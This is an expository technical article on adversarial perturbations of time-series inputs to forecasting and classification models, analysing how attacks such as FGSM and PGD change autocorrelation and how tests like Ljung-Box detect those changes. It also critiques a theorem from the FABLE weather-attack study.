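# Preserving autocorrelation in adversarial time-series inputs

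## Autocorrelation, adversarial perturbations and natural dynamics

An adversarial input is a signal that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the early research on them used photographs, where a change too faint to see can make the model mislabel the image. The same methods work on time series such as heart recordings, electricity demand or rainfall.

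Values in a time series depend on their neighbours. The temperature at noon is close to the temperature a minute earlier, and a thermometer record that jumps up and down by half a degree every minute looks wrong even if each reading is plausible. Statisticians measure this dependence with the autocorrelation. Attack methods from image research do not protect it and often damage it. Preserving it matters when testing a model's robustness, because a failure on data that no sensor would record is weaker evidence of danger than a failure on plausible data.

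### Series, windows and maps

A time series is an ordered list of values $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, normally one per minute, day or other fixed step. A forecasting model takes a window of consecutive past values and predicts the values that come next, then the window moves on by one step. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, so a single measurement appears in many inputs, which doesn't happen in a collection of separate photographs. Models that classify a series, for instance by telling one kind of coffee bean from another by its spectrum, usually take the whole recording as one input.

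Weather models work on gridded series, in which every time step is a map. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), a study of adversarial attacks on weather forecasting, uses rainfall and temperature maps of North America with 1,320 one-degree grid cells. Each cell has its own time series, and the values depend on one another across both time and space.

### Measuring the dependence

The autocorrelation at lag $l$ is the correlation between a series and itself shifted by $l$ time steps, after subtraction of the mean. For $n$ values with mean $\bar{x}$, BYU-Idaho's *Autocorrelation Concepts*, a university course page, gives the sample version as

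$$\rho_l = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-l}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t+l}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

The series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 has mean 4, so its deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 1, 2, 2, 1, −1, −2. The squared deviations add up to 20, which is the denominator of the autocorrelation at every lag. At lag 1, the products of each deviation and the next are 2, −1, 2, 4, 2, −1, 2. They add up to 10, so $\rho_1 = 10/20 = 0.5$. At lag 2 the products add up to −4, which gives −0.2. At lag 3 they add up to −11, which gives −0.55. This is negative because values three steps apart mostly lie on opposite sides of the mean.

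The sign of an autocorrelation has the same meaning as that of an ordinary correlation. A positive value means that unusually high values tend to follow high ones, and a negative value means that low ones tend to follow high ones (Hoekstra, 2025, *Autocorrelation*). Daily diary data may show a peak at lag 7 because Mondays resemble other Mondays.

Autocorrelation depends on order. Rearranging the eight values as 2, 6, 3, 5, 2, 6, 3, 5 lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.5 to −0.8 but leaves the mean, variance and histogram unchanged.

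Autocorrelation estimates from short windows can be unreliable. Autocorrelation plots usually include 95% bounds that show how large a value pure noise could produce, with $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ as the standard approximation. For eight values the bounds are ±0.69, so the 0.5 above could easily be due to chance. An attack that reproduces the autocorrelation of a very short window is therefore matching a rough estimate, which may not reflect the process that generated the data.

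The power spectrum holds the same information, sorted by frequency. It splits the variance of a series among slow and fast cycles. If $c_l$ stands for the numerator above divided by $n$, the power at frequency $\omega$ is

$$P(\omega) = c_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{n-1} c_l \cos(\omega l)$$

so anyone who knows the variance and all the autocorrelations can compute the spectrum, and the reverse also holds. In the smooth version of the example, 99.5% of the variance belongs to the slowest cycle, a single rise and fall over the window. In the rearranged version, 90% belongs to the fastest cycle that the data can show, the one that changes sign at every step. High autocorrelation at short lags and power at low frequencies are two descriptions of one fact.

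For maps the usual measure is Moran's *I*, which captures how strongly nearby places on one map have similar values. Schmal, Myung and colleagues (2017), in *Moran's I quantifies spatio-temporal pattern formation in neural imaging data*, define it, for $N$ places, in a form equivalent to

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

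Moran's index has the same structure as the autocorrelation, but a weight $w_{ij}$ replaces the lag in determining which places count as neighbours. Schmal and colleagues illustrate it on a 10 × 10 grid of black and white cells, with weight 1 for adjacent cells and 0 for all others. Large uniform patches give a value near 1, and a checkerboard gives −1. A million random patterns averaged about −0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Deng and colleagues instead weight every pair of places by the inverse of the distance between them. *Spatial autocorrelation equation based on Moran's index* (Chen, 2023) shows that the weights alone determine the smallest and largest values the index can take, which need not be −1 and 1. Values from studies that use different weights are therefore not directly comparable. Comparing the same map before and after an attack, with the same weights, avoids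 this problem.

### How an attack builds a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an input $x$ to make the model's output wrong (an untargeted attack) or to push it to a particular value (a targeted attack). A norm bound limits the size of $\delta$. The most common bound, according to Su and colleagues, keeps every entry of $\delta$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

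Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which reaches that limit in one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is about the correct answer $y$. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate.

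A linear model shows why. If the output is $\sum_t w_t x_t$, the perturbation changes it by $\sum_t w_t \delta_t$. The bound restricts each $\delta_t$ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own by adding $\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting $\epsilon$ where it is negative. The total change is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which grows with the number of inputs even though the bound stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this the main cause of adversarial examples.

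The argument applies fairly well to time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ against a deep network on 85 public datasets and cut its accuracy by 43.2% on average. Networks classifying short series were harder to fool, as the linear account predicts.

Every time step thus receives a change of the same size (or none, if its gradient is exactly zero), and the direction at each step depends on that step's own gradient entry. Nothing in the rule ties $\delta_t$ to $\delta_{t+1}$. For example, a toy model might forecast the next value as $3x_n - 3x_{n-1} + x_{n-2}$, which extends a parabola through the last three values. The eight-value series above ends in 5, 3, 2, so the forecast is 2. Suppose the true next value is 1, so that a higher forecast means a larger error.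 With $\epsilon = 0.5$, FGSM changes the ending to 5.5, 2.5, 2.5, and the forecast rises to 5.5. The perturbation is a sawtooth whose sign flips from step to step. If the model instead averages the last three values, all its weights are positive, so FGSM adds 0.5 to each value and the forecast rises only from 3.33 to 3.83. The jaggedness therefore comes from the model's gradient, not from the sign function itself. It tends to arise in models that respond to differences between neighbouring values, and FGSM has no term to reduce it.

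Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right)\right)$$

and start from a random point near the original input. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ brings back any value that has left it. Under the usual bound, projection means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, again one time step at a time. The final changes need not all have the same size, but they are as free of one another as before. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is their reason for treating it as close to the strongest attack that gradients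 alone can provide. They also remark that richer notions of similarity than the norm bound are an important direction for research. In their framework, that means a different choice of $S$, and a constraint on autocorrelation is one such choice.

Both methods need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, which use full knowledge of the model. A black-box attack has access only to inputs and outputs. An attacker without access to the model can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Deng and colleagues argue that the white-box assumption is justified for weather forecasting because developers have published the trained parameters of most popular models. The assumption also suits robustness testing, which aims to find the worst case.

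A norm bound does not depend on the order of the values in $\delta$. The common norms are computed from the largest absolute value, the sum of the absolute values or the sum of their squares, so reordering a perturbation in time leaves its norm unchanged. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and eight steps, four pluses followed by four minuses have the same norms as alternating pluses and minuses. Yet the lag-1 autocorrelation of the perturbation is 0.625 for the first and −0.875 for the second, and the altered series takes on some of that autocorrelation. The model's output does depend on order. In the parabola example, moving the single minus from the middle to the front changes the effect on the forecast from a rise of 3.5 to a fall of 0.5.

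A bound that is small relative to the range of the data can still be large relative to the steps between neighbouring values. If each value can move by up to $\epsilon$, the difference between two neighbours can change by up to $2\epsilon$. A series with standard deviation 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.99 has typical steps of about 0.14, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows a step to change by up to 0.2, which is more than its typical size.

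### Three meanings of "natural dynamics"

Staying within natural dynamics can mean preserving the autocorrelation of the series, preserving its local smoothness or shape, or keeping it within what the system that produced the data could generate. An attack can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

*Autocorrelation.* Deng and colleagues distinguish how close an altered input is to the original, measured by a norm, from how realistic it is, measured by two averages. $R_T$ is the mean absolute change in temporal autocorrelation over all lags and grid cells, and $R_S$ is the mean absolute change in Moran's *I* over the maps in the window. Both are useful, but many different series share the same autocorrelations. For example, the hump 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 has the same autocorrelation at every lag as the valley 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, which is the hump turned upside down.

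Statisticians use this freedom to make surrogate data, artificial series that keep some properties of a recording and lose the rest. One recipe splits the series into waves, keeps each wave's strength and randomises its phase, meaning where its peaks fall. *Heart Rate Variability*, which applies the recipe to the intervals between heartbeats, notes that it preserves the correlations exactly and removes other temporal structure. In recordings of natural sound, it also removes sudden onsets, according to *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026). A small $\epsilon$ would rule out changes this drastic, but the protection would then come from the norm bound rather than from preserving the autocorrelation.

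*Smoothness and shape* constraints require the perturbed series to look normal to a person viewing a plot, with steps of the usual size and peaks in the usual places. A slow drift added to a noisy series easily satisfies these constraints because it hardly changes any single step, but it raises the autocorrelation over a long window.

Reachability is the strictest reading and the hardest to check. Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, define a dynamical system by a time index, a space of possible states and a rule that carries each state forward; the resulting path is a trajectory. An altered series is reachable if some trajectory of the real system, under inputs it could really receive, would have produced that record. If the system is deterministic and has no outside inputs, its starting state fixes everything after it. If the sensors also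 capture the full state without error, changing one later value and leaving the rest alone gives an impossible record, however small the change. In practice, noise, hidden variables and outside influences give an attacker room to make reachable changes.

A series of inputs can be unreachable even when each one looks realistic. Su and colleagues observe that past measurements are fixed, whereas standard attacks treat every window separately and may assign two different values to the same moment. Both windows can be smooth and have the right autocorrelation, yet no single history could contain both. Conversely, a reachable input can have an unusual autocorrelation. For example, switching an electric heater on and off every minute produces a jagged power reading whose autocorrelation is quite unlike the household's usual one.

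## What the algebra says about added perturbations

Preserved autocorrelation is the easiest of the three meanings to treat exactly, because the autocorrelation of a sum follows from the properties of its parts.

### The mixing formula

Let the clean series $x$ have variance $\sigma_x^2$ and autocorrelation $\rho_x(l)$, and let the perturbation $\delta$ have variance $\sigma_\delta^2$ and autocorrelation $\rho_\delta(l)$. The autocovariance of the altered series $x+\delta$ at lag $l$ is the average product of two of its values $l$ steps apart, after subtraction of the mean. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

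$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t+l}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta_t, \delta_{t+l}) + \mathrm{Cov}(x_t, \delta_{t+l}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta_t, x_{t+l})$$

The last two are cross terms, which link the perturbation to the signal. If the two are uncorrelated at every lag, the cross terms vanish. Dividing what remains by the new variance, $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\delta^2$, gives

$$\rho_{x+\delta}(l) = \frac{\sigma_x^2\,\rho_x(l) + \sigma_\delta^2\,\rho_\delta(l)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\delta^2} = \rho_x(l) + w\,\bigl(\rho_\delta(l)-\rho_x(l)\bigr), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\delta^2}$$

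If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the signal at every lag, the autocorrelation of their sum is the average of their autocorrelations, weighted by variance. A perturbation with the same autocorrelation as the signal therefore leaves the autocorrelation unchanged, however large it is. Otherwise the shift grows with the perturbation's variance, so halving every value of a small perturbation cuts the shift to about a quarter. A constant offset has no effect because its variance is zero.

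The formula describes long series from a stationary process, meaning one whose statistical properties stay the same over time. In a single short window, even a random perturbation will have some chance correlation with the signal.

### A worked example

A first-order autoregressive series is a standard model of a slowly varying measurement. Each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

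$$x_t = 0.95\,x_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

With noise of variance 0.0975, the series has variance 1 and its autocorrelation at lag $l$ is $0.95^l$. Suppose an attacker adds $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ to every value. The perturbation has variance 0.01, so its weight $w$ is just under 1%. The table gives the lag-1 autocorrelation of the series and of its increments (the differences between consecutive values) for three ways of choosing the signs.

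| Perturbation of ±0.1 | Perturbation, lag 1 | Altered series, lag 1 | Altered increments, lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.950 | −0.025 |
| Random signs | 0 | 0.941 | −0.104 |
| Sawtooth (sign flips at every step) | −1 | 0.931 | −0.304 |
| Slow (sign flips about once in 40 steps) | 0.95 | 0.950 | −0.025 |

Among perturbations of this size that are unrelated to the signal, the sawtooth lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation the most, but only by 0.019. It changes the lag-2 autocorrelation even less, raising it from 0.9025 to 0.9035, because values two steps apart receive the same change.

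The sawtooth affects the increments much more strongly. The variance of the increments of any stationary series is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho(1))$, which is only 0.1 for this signal because neighbouring values are so alike. The sawtooth adds or subtracts 0.2 at each step, which contributes a variance of 0.04, so its share of the variance rises from 1% in the series to 0.04/0.14, or 29%, in the increments. The lag-1 covariance of the clean increments is $2\rho(1)-\rho(0)-\rho(2) = -0.0025$, or −0.025 as a correlation. The sawtooth adds −0.04 to this covariance, so the lag-1 correlation of the perturbed increments is −0.0425/0.14, or −0.304.

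A study that measures autocorrelation only in the values can therefore report almost no change for a perturbation that is obvious in the steps between them. Measuring the steps as well would still not reveal the slow perturbation.

### Cross terms from a gradient

An attacker who follows a model's gradient chooses the signs with the input in view, so the cross terms need not vanish. For a small perturbation, they change the autocorrelation by approximately

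$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_t,\delta_{t+l}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta_t,x_{t+l}) - 2\rho_x(l)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t,\delta_t)}{\sigma_x^2}$$

The cross terms are proportional to the size of the perturbation, whereas the shift in the mixing formula is proportional to its square. Reducing the perturbation tenfold reduces the cross terms tenfold and the mixing shift a hundredfold, so the cross terms can matter most under a tight norm bound.

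A perturbation can correlate with the signal without shifting the autocorrelation much. If $\delta$ is a fraction of $x$, the altered series is a rescaled copy of the original, and the three terms cancel. The shift is small if the attacker adds 0.1 to every value above the mean and subtracts 0.1 from every value below it. Assuming normally distributed noise, the lag-1 autocorrelation in the example then moves only from 0.950 to 0.949.

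A perturbation changes the autocorrelation far more when it is correlated with the local roughness of the signal. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 wherever a value lies above the average of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.1 wherever it lies below. This enlarges every small bump, so the lag-1 autocorrelation falls to 0.905, more than twice the drop from the sawtooth, and the variance of the increments doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Reversing all the signs smooths the series and raises the autocorrelation to 0.972.

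Whether a real attack does either depends on the model. For a linear forecaster, the gradient points along the same fixed weights or directly against them, depending on the sign of the forecast error, so cross terms arise only if that sign is related to the signal. A classifier that responds to the roughness of its input would have a gradient much like the bump-enlarging pattern. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the input in ways that no general formula captures, so the cross terms have to be measured.

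### Sampling error

Anyone who has the clean series can detect all of these shifts by comparing it directly with the altered one. Deng and colleagues' $R_T$ makes this kind of comparison. An observer who has only the altered series must judge whether its autocorrelation is unusual, even though estimates from limited data vary by chance.

For white noise, a series with no dependence between its values, the sample autocorrelation at any nonzero lag is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the series. Imperial College London's *Lecture 7* (2011) credits this result to the statistician M. S. Bartlett, who published it in 1946. The standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is about 0.032 for 1,000 values, so a shift of 0.019 would be too small to notice even in a series of that length.

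White noise is the wrong yardstick for a strongly dependent series, though. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University give the general large-sample formula for Gaussian processes. For a single lag $l$ it reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho_l) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=-\infty}^{\infty}\Bigl[\rho(s)^2+\rho(s+l)\rho(s-l)+2\rho(l)^2\rho(s)^2-4\rho(l)\rho(s)\rho(s-l)\Bigr]$$

For white noise the sum is 1. For a first-order autoregressive series with coefficient $\varphi$, it is $1-\varphi^2$ at lag 1 and approaches $(1+\varphi^2)/(1-\varphi^2)$ at long lags. With a coefficient of 0.95, the standard error is 31% of the white-noise value at lag 1 and approaches 4.4 times that value at long lags. For this series, the usual bounds of $\pm1.96/\sqrt{T}$ on autocorrelation plots are therefore too wide at short lags and much too narrow at long ones.

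| Length $T$ | Standard error, white noise | Standard error at lag 1, coefficient 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.289 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

The sawtooth shifts the autocorrelation of the series by 0.019, which reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 1,000 values. In the increments, which are close to white noise when clean, the shift is 0.279 and reaches the same threshold at about 50 values. The shifts from random signs reach it at roughly 4,200 values in the series or 610 in the increments. These figures are optimistic because they assume the observer already knows the correct autocorrelation.

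At $T=12$, the window length in Deng and colleagues' experiments, the large-sample formula is only a rough guide. Lecture notes from Lancaster University explain that the mean and variance of highly autocorrelated series are hard to estimate precisely, and give the variance of the sample mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{n}\left\{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\rho_j\right\}$$

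For windows of 12 values from the example series, most of the variance (0.82) lies between windows, and on average only 0.18 remains around a window's own mean. A perturbation of ±0.1 then has a weight of about 5% instead of 1%. Dividing the average lag-1 covariance within a window by the average variance gives 0.60 for the clean series and 0.52 with the sawtooth. This shift of 0.08 is four times the long-run figure for the same perturbation, though it is still small compared with chance variation. Because the shift depends on window length, average changes in autocorrelation are hard to compare between studies that use different window lengths.

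*The Variance of Sample Autocorrelations* shows that using Bartlett's formula is also unjustified for series whose volatility changes over time as in ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity) models, such as financial returns. For these series, a threshold based on the formula could produce false alarms or miss real changes.

### Testing the residuals of a model

An observer can examine the series indirectly by fitting a model to it and checking the residuals, the parts of the values that the model fails to predict. If the model is right, the residuals are white noise, so autocorrelation in them is a warning that the model doesn't fit the series.

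In the example, the residual of the altered series is

$$x'_t - 0.95\,x'_{t-1} = \eta_t + \delta_t - 0.95\,\delta_{t-1}$$

where $x'$ is the altered series. The model removes the slow signal and leaves only its small fresh noise. For the sawtooth, $\delta_t - 0.95\,\delta_{t-1}$ alternates between $+0.195$ and $-0.195$, which is large beside noise with a standard deviation of 0.31. The residuals have an autocorrelation of −0.28 at lag 1, +0.28 at lag 2 and so on.

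The Ljung–Box test combines the evidence from several lags. If $r_k$ is the residual autocorrelation at lag $k$, the test statistic for the first $h$ lags is

$$Q = T(T+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{T-k}$$

For white-noise residuals, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $h$ degrees of freedom, minus one for each autoregressive or moving-average coefficient estimated from the same data. With ten lags and a model fixed in advance, $Q$ exceeds 18.3 for white noise only 5% of the time. At $T=100$ the sawtooth pushes the average $Q$ above 75, so the test would almost always detect it. At $T=12$ with three lags, the sawtooth adds only about 3 to $Q$ and the threshold is 7.8, so the test would usually miss it.

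Fitting the coefficient to the altered series hardly helps the attacker. The estimate drops to about 0.93, but the residuals still have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.26. Random signs are harder to detect because they produce a residual autocorrelation of −0.08 at lag 1 and none at other lags, which adds less than 1 to $Q$ at $T=100$. The slow perturbation leaves the residuals uncorrelated, so the test can't detect it at any series length.

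The Ljung–Box test will also reject a model that fits the clean data badly, even without an attack. It responds only to correlation, so residuals can pass even if they depend on one another in more complicated ways. Other residual tests are designed for such dependence, but Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, usually prefer to compare the raw series with surrogate data that share its autocorrelation.

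### Changing only the Fourier phases

Surrogate data rely on the link between autocorrelation and power spectrum, which is known as the Wiener–Khinchin theorem. A version for finite data makes it easy to see why the phases don't matter. The discrete Fourier transform splits $N$ values into waves and gives each wave a complex coefficient $X_k$, whose size is the wave's strength and whose angle is its phase. If the series wraps around, so that the first value follows the last, its circular autocovariance is

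$$c^{\circ}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t\,x_{t+l} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|X_k|^2\,e^{2\pi i k l/N}$$

with the mean already subtracted from $x$. The phases have disappeared, because each coefficient multiplies its own complex conjugate. Turning $X_k$ into $X_k e^{i\theta_k}$ therefore leaves the circular autocovariance exactly as it was at every lag, whatever the angles $\theta_k$. The only condition is that matching positive and negative frequencies turn by opposite angles, which keeps the series real.

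The ordinary autocorrelation has no such guarantee. At lag $l$, the circular version also includes the pairs that wrap around the end, which are $N-l$ steps apart in the recording. The circular autocorrelation is therefore the sum $\rho_l+\rho_{N-l}$. Phase changes preserve this sum but can alter its two parts. For example, the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 has $\rho_1=0.5$ and $\rho_7=0.2$. Moving its first three values to the end changes only the phases and gives 6, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 3, 5. This series has $\rho_1=0.6$ and $\rho_7=0.1$, so the sum is still 0.7.

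In a long recording the difference is often negligible, but a mismatch between the two ends can make it visible. In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz randomised the phases of a very smooth series of 1,500 values whose start and end were far apart. In the Fourier transform, that gap acts as a sudden jump, which contains power at all frequencies with finely tuned phases. The jump made up only 0.45% of the total power, but randomising the phases spread it along the whole series as visible high-frequency "crinkliness". A stretch of 1,350 values with nearly matching ends did not have this problem. Theiler and colleagues likewise advise trimming a series until its ends match.

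A norm bound limits how far an attacker can shift the phases. Shifting a wave's phase by an angle $\theta$ changes the wave by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its amplitude. If the series has variance 1 and the perturbation stays within ±0.1, the typical shift, weighted by each wave's power, is at most about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. Such a perturbation must be correlated with the signal, because the cross terms exactly cancel the variance it adds.

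### What surrogate data lose

Theiler and colleagues wanted to test whether a recording contains more structure than a linear random process would produce. To make a surrogate, they rotated each Fourier coefficient by an independent random angle between 0 and $2\pi$. They did not try to keep the changes small.

A spike or a sudden onset exists only because many waves peak together. Randomizing the phases destroys that alignment and spreads the energy along the series. A heart recording, for instance, would lose its sharp beats and become irregular fluctuations with the same spectrum.

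The direction of time disappears as well. As Schreiber and Schmitz point out, the power spectrum contains no information about it. Reversing a series leaves even the ordinary autocorrelation unchanged at every lag, since each pair of values keeps its distance. A simple statistic from Theiler and colleagues detects the difference:

$$Q_{\mathrm{rev}} = \frac{\langle (x_{t+m}-x_t)^3\rangle}{\langle (x_{t+m}-x_t)^2\rangle}$$

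The angle brackets stand for averages over time. The cube keeps the sign of each change and gives large changes extra weight. The series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 rises slowly and falls abruptly, and with $m=1$ the statistic is −3.3. Reversing the series changes the statistic to +3.3. If the data were the water level in a tank that fills slowly and empties quickly through a valve, the reversed record would have the same autocorrelation as the original, but it would show the tank filling abruptly and emptying slowly, which makes no physical sense.

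Theiler and colleagues plotted a chaotic series from the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on past values, among seven surrogates, and remarked that it is often not obvious by eye which series is real. A numerical test can distinguish them, but its success depends on the sampling interval and the quality of the analysis. They estimated the correlation dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the motion, from 4,096 values. With samples 3 time units apart, the real series differed from its surrogates by a very large margin. With samples 0.1 units apart and a deliberately poor analysis, the difference never exceeded three standard deviations.

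Some recordings are hard to distinguish from their surrogates with a given test. Schreiber and Schmitz compared 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate measure, with 99 surrogates that kept its spectrum and histogram. A nonlinear predictor did no better on the real data than on the surrogates. They think the most likely explanation is that the climate process is nonlinear but one monthly series captures too little of it. Preserving autocorrelation and histogram may be nearly enough to make a series like this look natural, though it clearly isn't enough for a heartbeat.

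### Theorem 1 of the FABLE study

Deng and colleagues present a theorem on which perturbations preserve autocorrelation. The theorem supports the design of FABLE, which splits weather data into frequency bands and allows larger changes in the high-frequency ones. Allowing larger changes there is surprising, because the sawtooth in the worked example has the highest possible frequency and does the most damage to autocorrelation at lag 1.

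The theorem concerns a single series of even length $T$, which the authors split with the Haar wavelet transform. For each pair of neighbouring values, the transform computes an approximation coefficient from their sum and a detail coefficient from their difference:

$$C^L_k = \frac{x_{2k-1}+x_{2k}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad C^H_k = \frac{x_{2k-1}-x_{2k}}{\sqrt2}$$

Changing $C^L_k$ moves both values of the pair in the same direction, and changing $C^H_k$ moves them in opposite directions. Let $\rho_A(l)$ be the autocorrelation after changes $\delta_A(k)$ to the approximation coefficients alone, and $\rho_D(l)$ the autocorrelation after changes $\delta_D(k)$ to the detail coefficients alone. The theorem makes two assumptions:

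- The detail coefficients are smaller overall: $\sum_k|C^H_k| \le \sum_k|C^L_k|$. This holds for most smooth data.
- The same limit applies to both kinds of change: $|\delta_A(k)|\le\epsilon^*$ and $|\delta_D(k)|\le\epsilon^*$ for every $k$.

Its conclusion is that the worst detail change does no more damage, summed over all lags, than the worst approximation change. If $S_D$ is the total of the absolute differences between $\rho_D(l)$ and $\rho(l)$ over the lags from 0 to $T-1$, and $S_A$ is the same total for $\rho_A(l)$, then

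$$\sup S_D \le \sup S_A$$

Here sup, the supremum, means the largest total that the allowed changes can reach or approach.

In their proof, Deng and colleagues expand both totals and replace every term by its absolute value, which gives an upper bound on each total. The two bounds share all their terms except one, which is $\epsilon^*(T/2+1)\sum_k|C^H_k|$ for detail changes and $\epsilon^*(T/2+1)\sum_k|C^L_k|$ for approximation changes. By the first assumption, the bound for detail changes is smaller. The proof then equates the suprema with these bounds, which requires some allowed change to reach each bound, but Deng and colleagues do not prove that one does. Without that step the argument fails, because a quantity with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger supremum.

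The bounds cannot be attained for practically any real series. At odd lags, the expansion contains $(C^L_k+C^H_k)/2$ and $(C^L_k-C^H_k)/2$, each multiplied by a different perturbation value. The proof replaces their combined size with $|C^L_k|+|C^H_k|$, but their absolute values add up only to the larger of $|C^L_k|$ and $|C^H_k|$. The bound is therefore too high whenever a pair has both a nonzero sum and a nonzero difference.

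The proof is flawed, and a small counterexample shows that the theorem is also false. Take the series 2.5, 0.5, −1, 1, −1.5, −1.5, which has mean 0. The sums of its pairs are 3, 0 and −3, and the differences are 2, −2 and 0, so it meets the first assumption. Now allow each value to move by 0.1. The detail change $+,-,-,+,+,-$ produces 2.6, 0.4, −1.1, 1.1, −1.4, −1.6, and the theorem's total is 3.35. No approximation change of the same size can give a total above 3.01. The theorem requires a series with variance 1, but dividing the series and the changes by the series' standard deviation, 1.47, shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the detail total is still larger. This series is rough, with a lag-1 autocorrelation near zero, so the inequality may well hold for smoother data.

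For smooth data, the theorem has a more serious problem in how it measures changes in autocorrelation. Deng and colleagues standardise the clean series to mean 0 and variance 1 and define $\rho(l)$ as the sum of the products $x_t x_{t+l}$. After the perturbation, they compute the same sum without subtracting the new mean or dividing by the new variance. Adding a constant to every value is an approximation change that alters nearly all of these products but leaves the true autocorrelation, which subtracts the mean, unchanged.

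For example, after the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2 is standardised, adding 0.1 to every value is an approximation change, and adding the sawtooth $+0.1, -0.1, \dots$ is a detail change of the same size.

| Change of size 0.1 | Total by the theorem's measure | Total change in mean-centred autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 2.01 | 0 |
| Sawtooth | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The constant is more than five times as damaging as the sawtooth by the theorem's measure, but it does no damage under the ordinary definition of autocorrelation. Deng and colleagues use a different measure in their experiments, $R_T$, which does subtract the mean and divide by the variance, so the theorem would not apply to $R_T$ even if its proof were valid.

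Under the ordinary definition, the comparison at lag 1 reverses for smooth signals, and detail changes can lower the autocorrelation more than approximation changes can. An approximation change moves the two values of each pair together, so its own lag-1 autocorrelation in a long series cannot fall below zero. By the mixing formula, an approximation change of ±0.1 that is unrelated to the signal can lower the autocorrelation of the autoregressive example to 0.941 at worst. A detail change of the same size can be a sawtooth, which lowers it to 0.931. Cross terms widen the gap if the attacker picks the sign for each pair to lower the autocorrelation as much as possible. The leading terms then give drops of about 0.018 for approximation changes and 0.030 for detail changes.

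FABLE may still preserve autocorrelation in practice, but experiments would have to show whether it does. Deng and colleagues also mention a simpler mechanism, in which perturbations are generally proportional to the coefficients they alter. Smooth data has small detail coefficients, so the changes to them would also be small and would disturb the autocorrelation little. This explanation drops the theorem's second assumption, that both kinds of change have the same limit.

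## Measurements of autocorrelation in attacked inputs

The earliest evidence of what real attacks do to autocorrelation came from looking at plots.

### Sawtooth patterns in plotted series

The first attacks on time-series models came directly from image research. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. BIM cut the network's average accuracy by 56.89%, more than FGSM did. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020) applied both methods to models that predict a number from several series at once.

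Researchers disagree about how visible the changes are. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues described the FGSM noise in a heart recording as imperceptible. According to *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* (2022), most attacks adapted from images leave sawtooth patterns and spikes, which people don't notice in a photograph but readily see in a plotted series. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) explains this by likening a change to one value in a series to a change to a whole line of an image.

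The same pattern appears in forecasting data. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, plotted a series after an FGSM attack and described a sawtooth-like pattern that clearly differs from the original. The change was less striking when an attack altered only a few values in each window. Their plot joins many windows that the attack altered separately, so some of the jaggedness may come from the joins.

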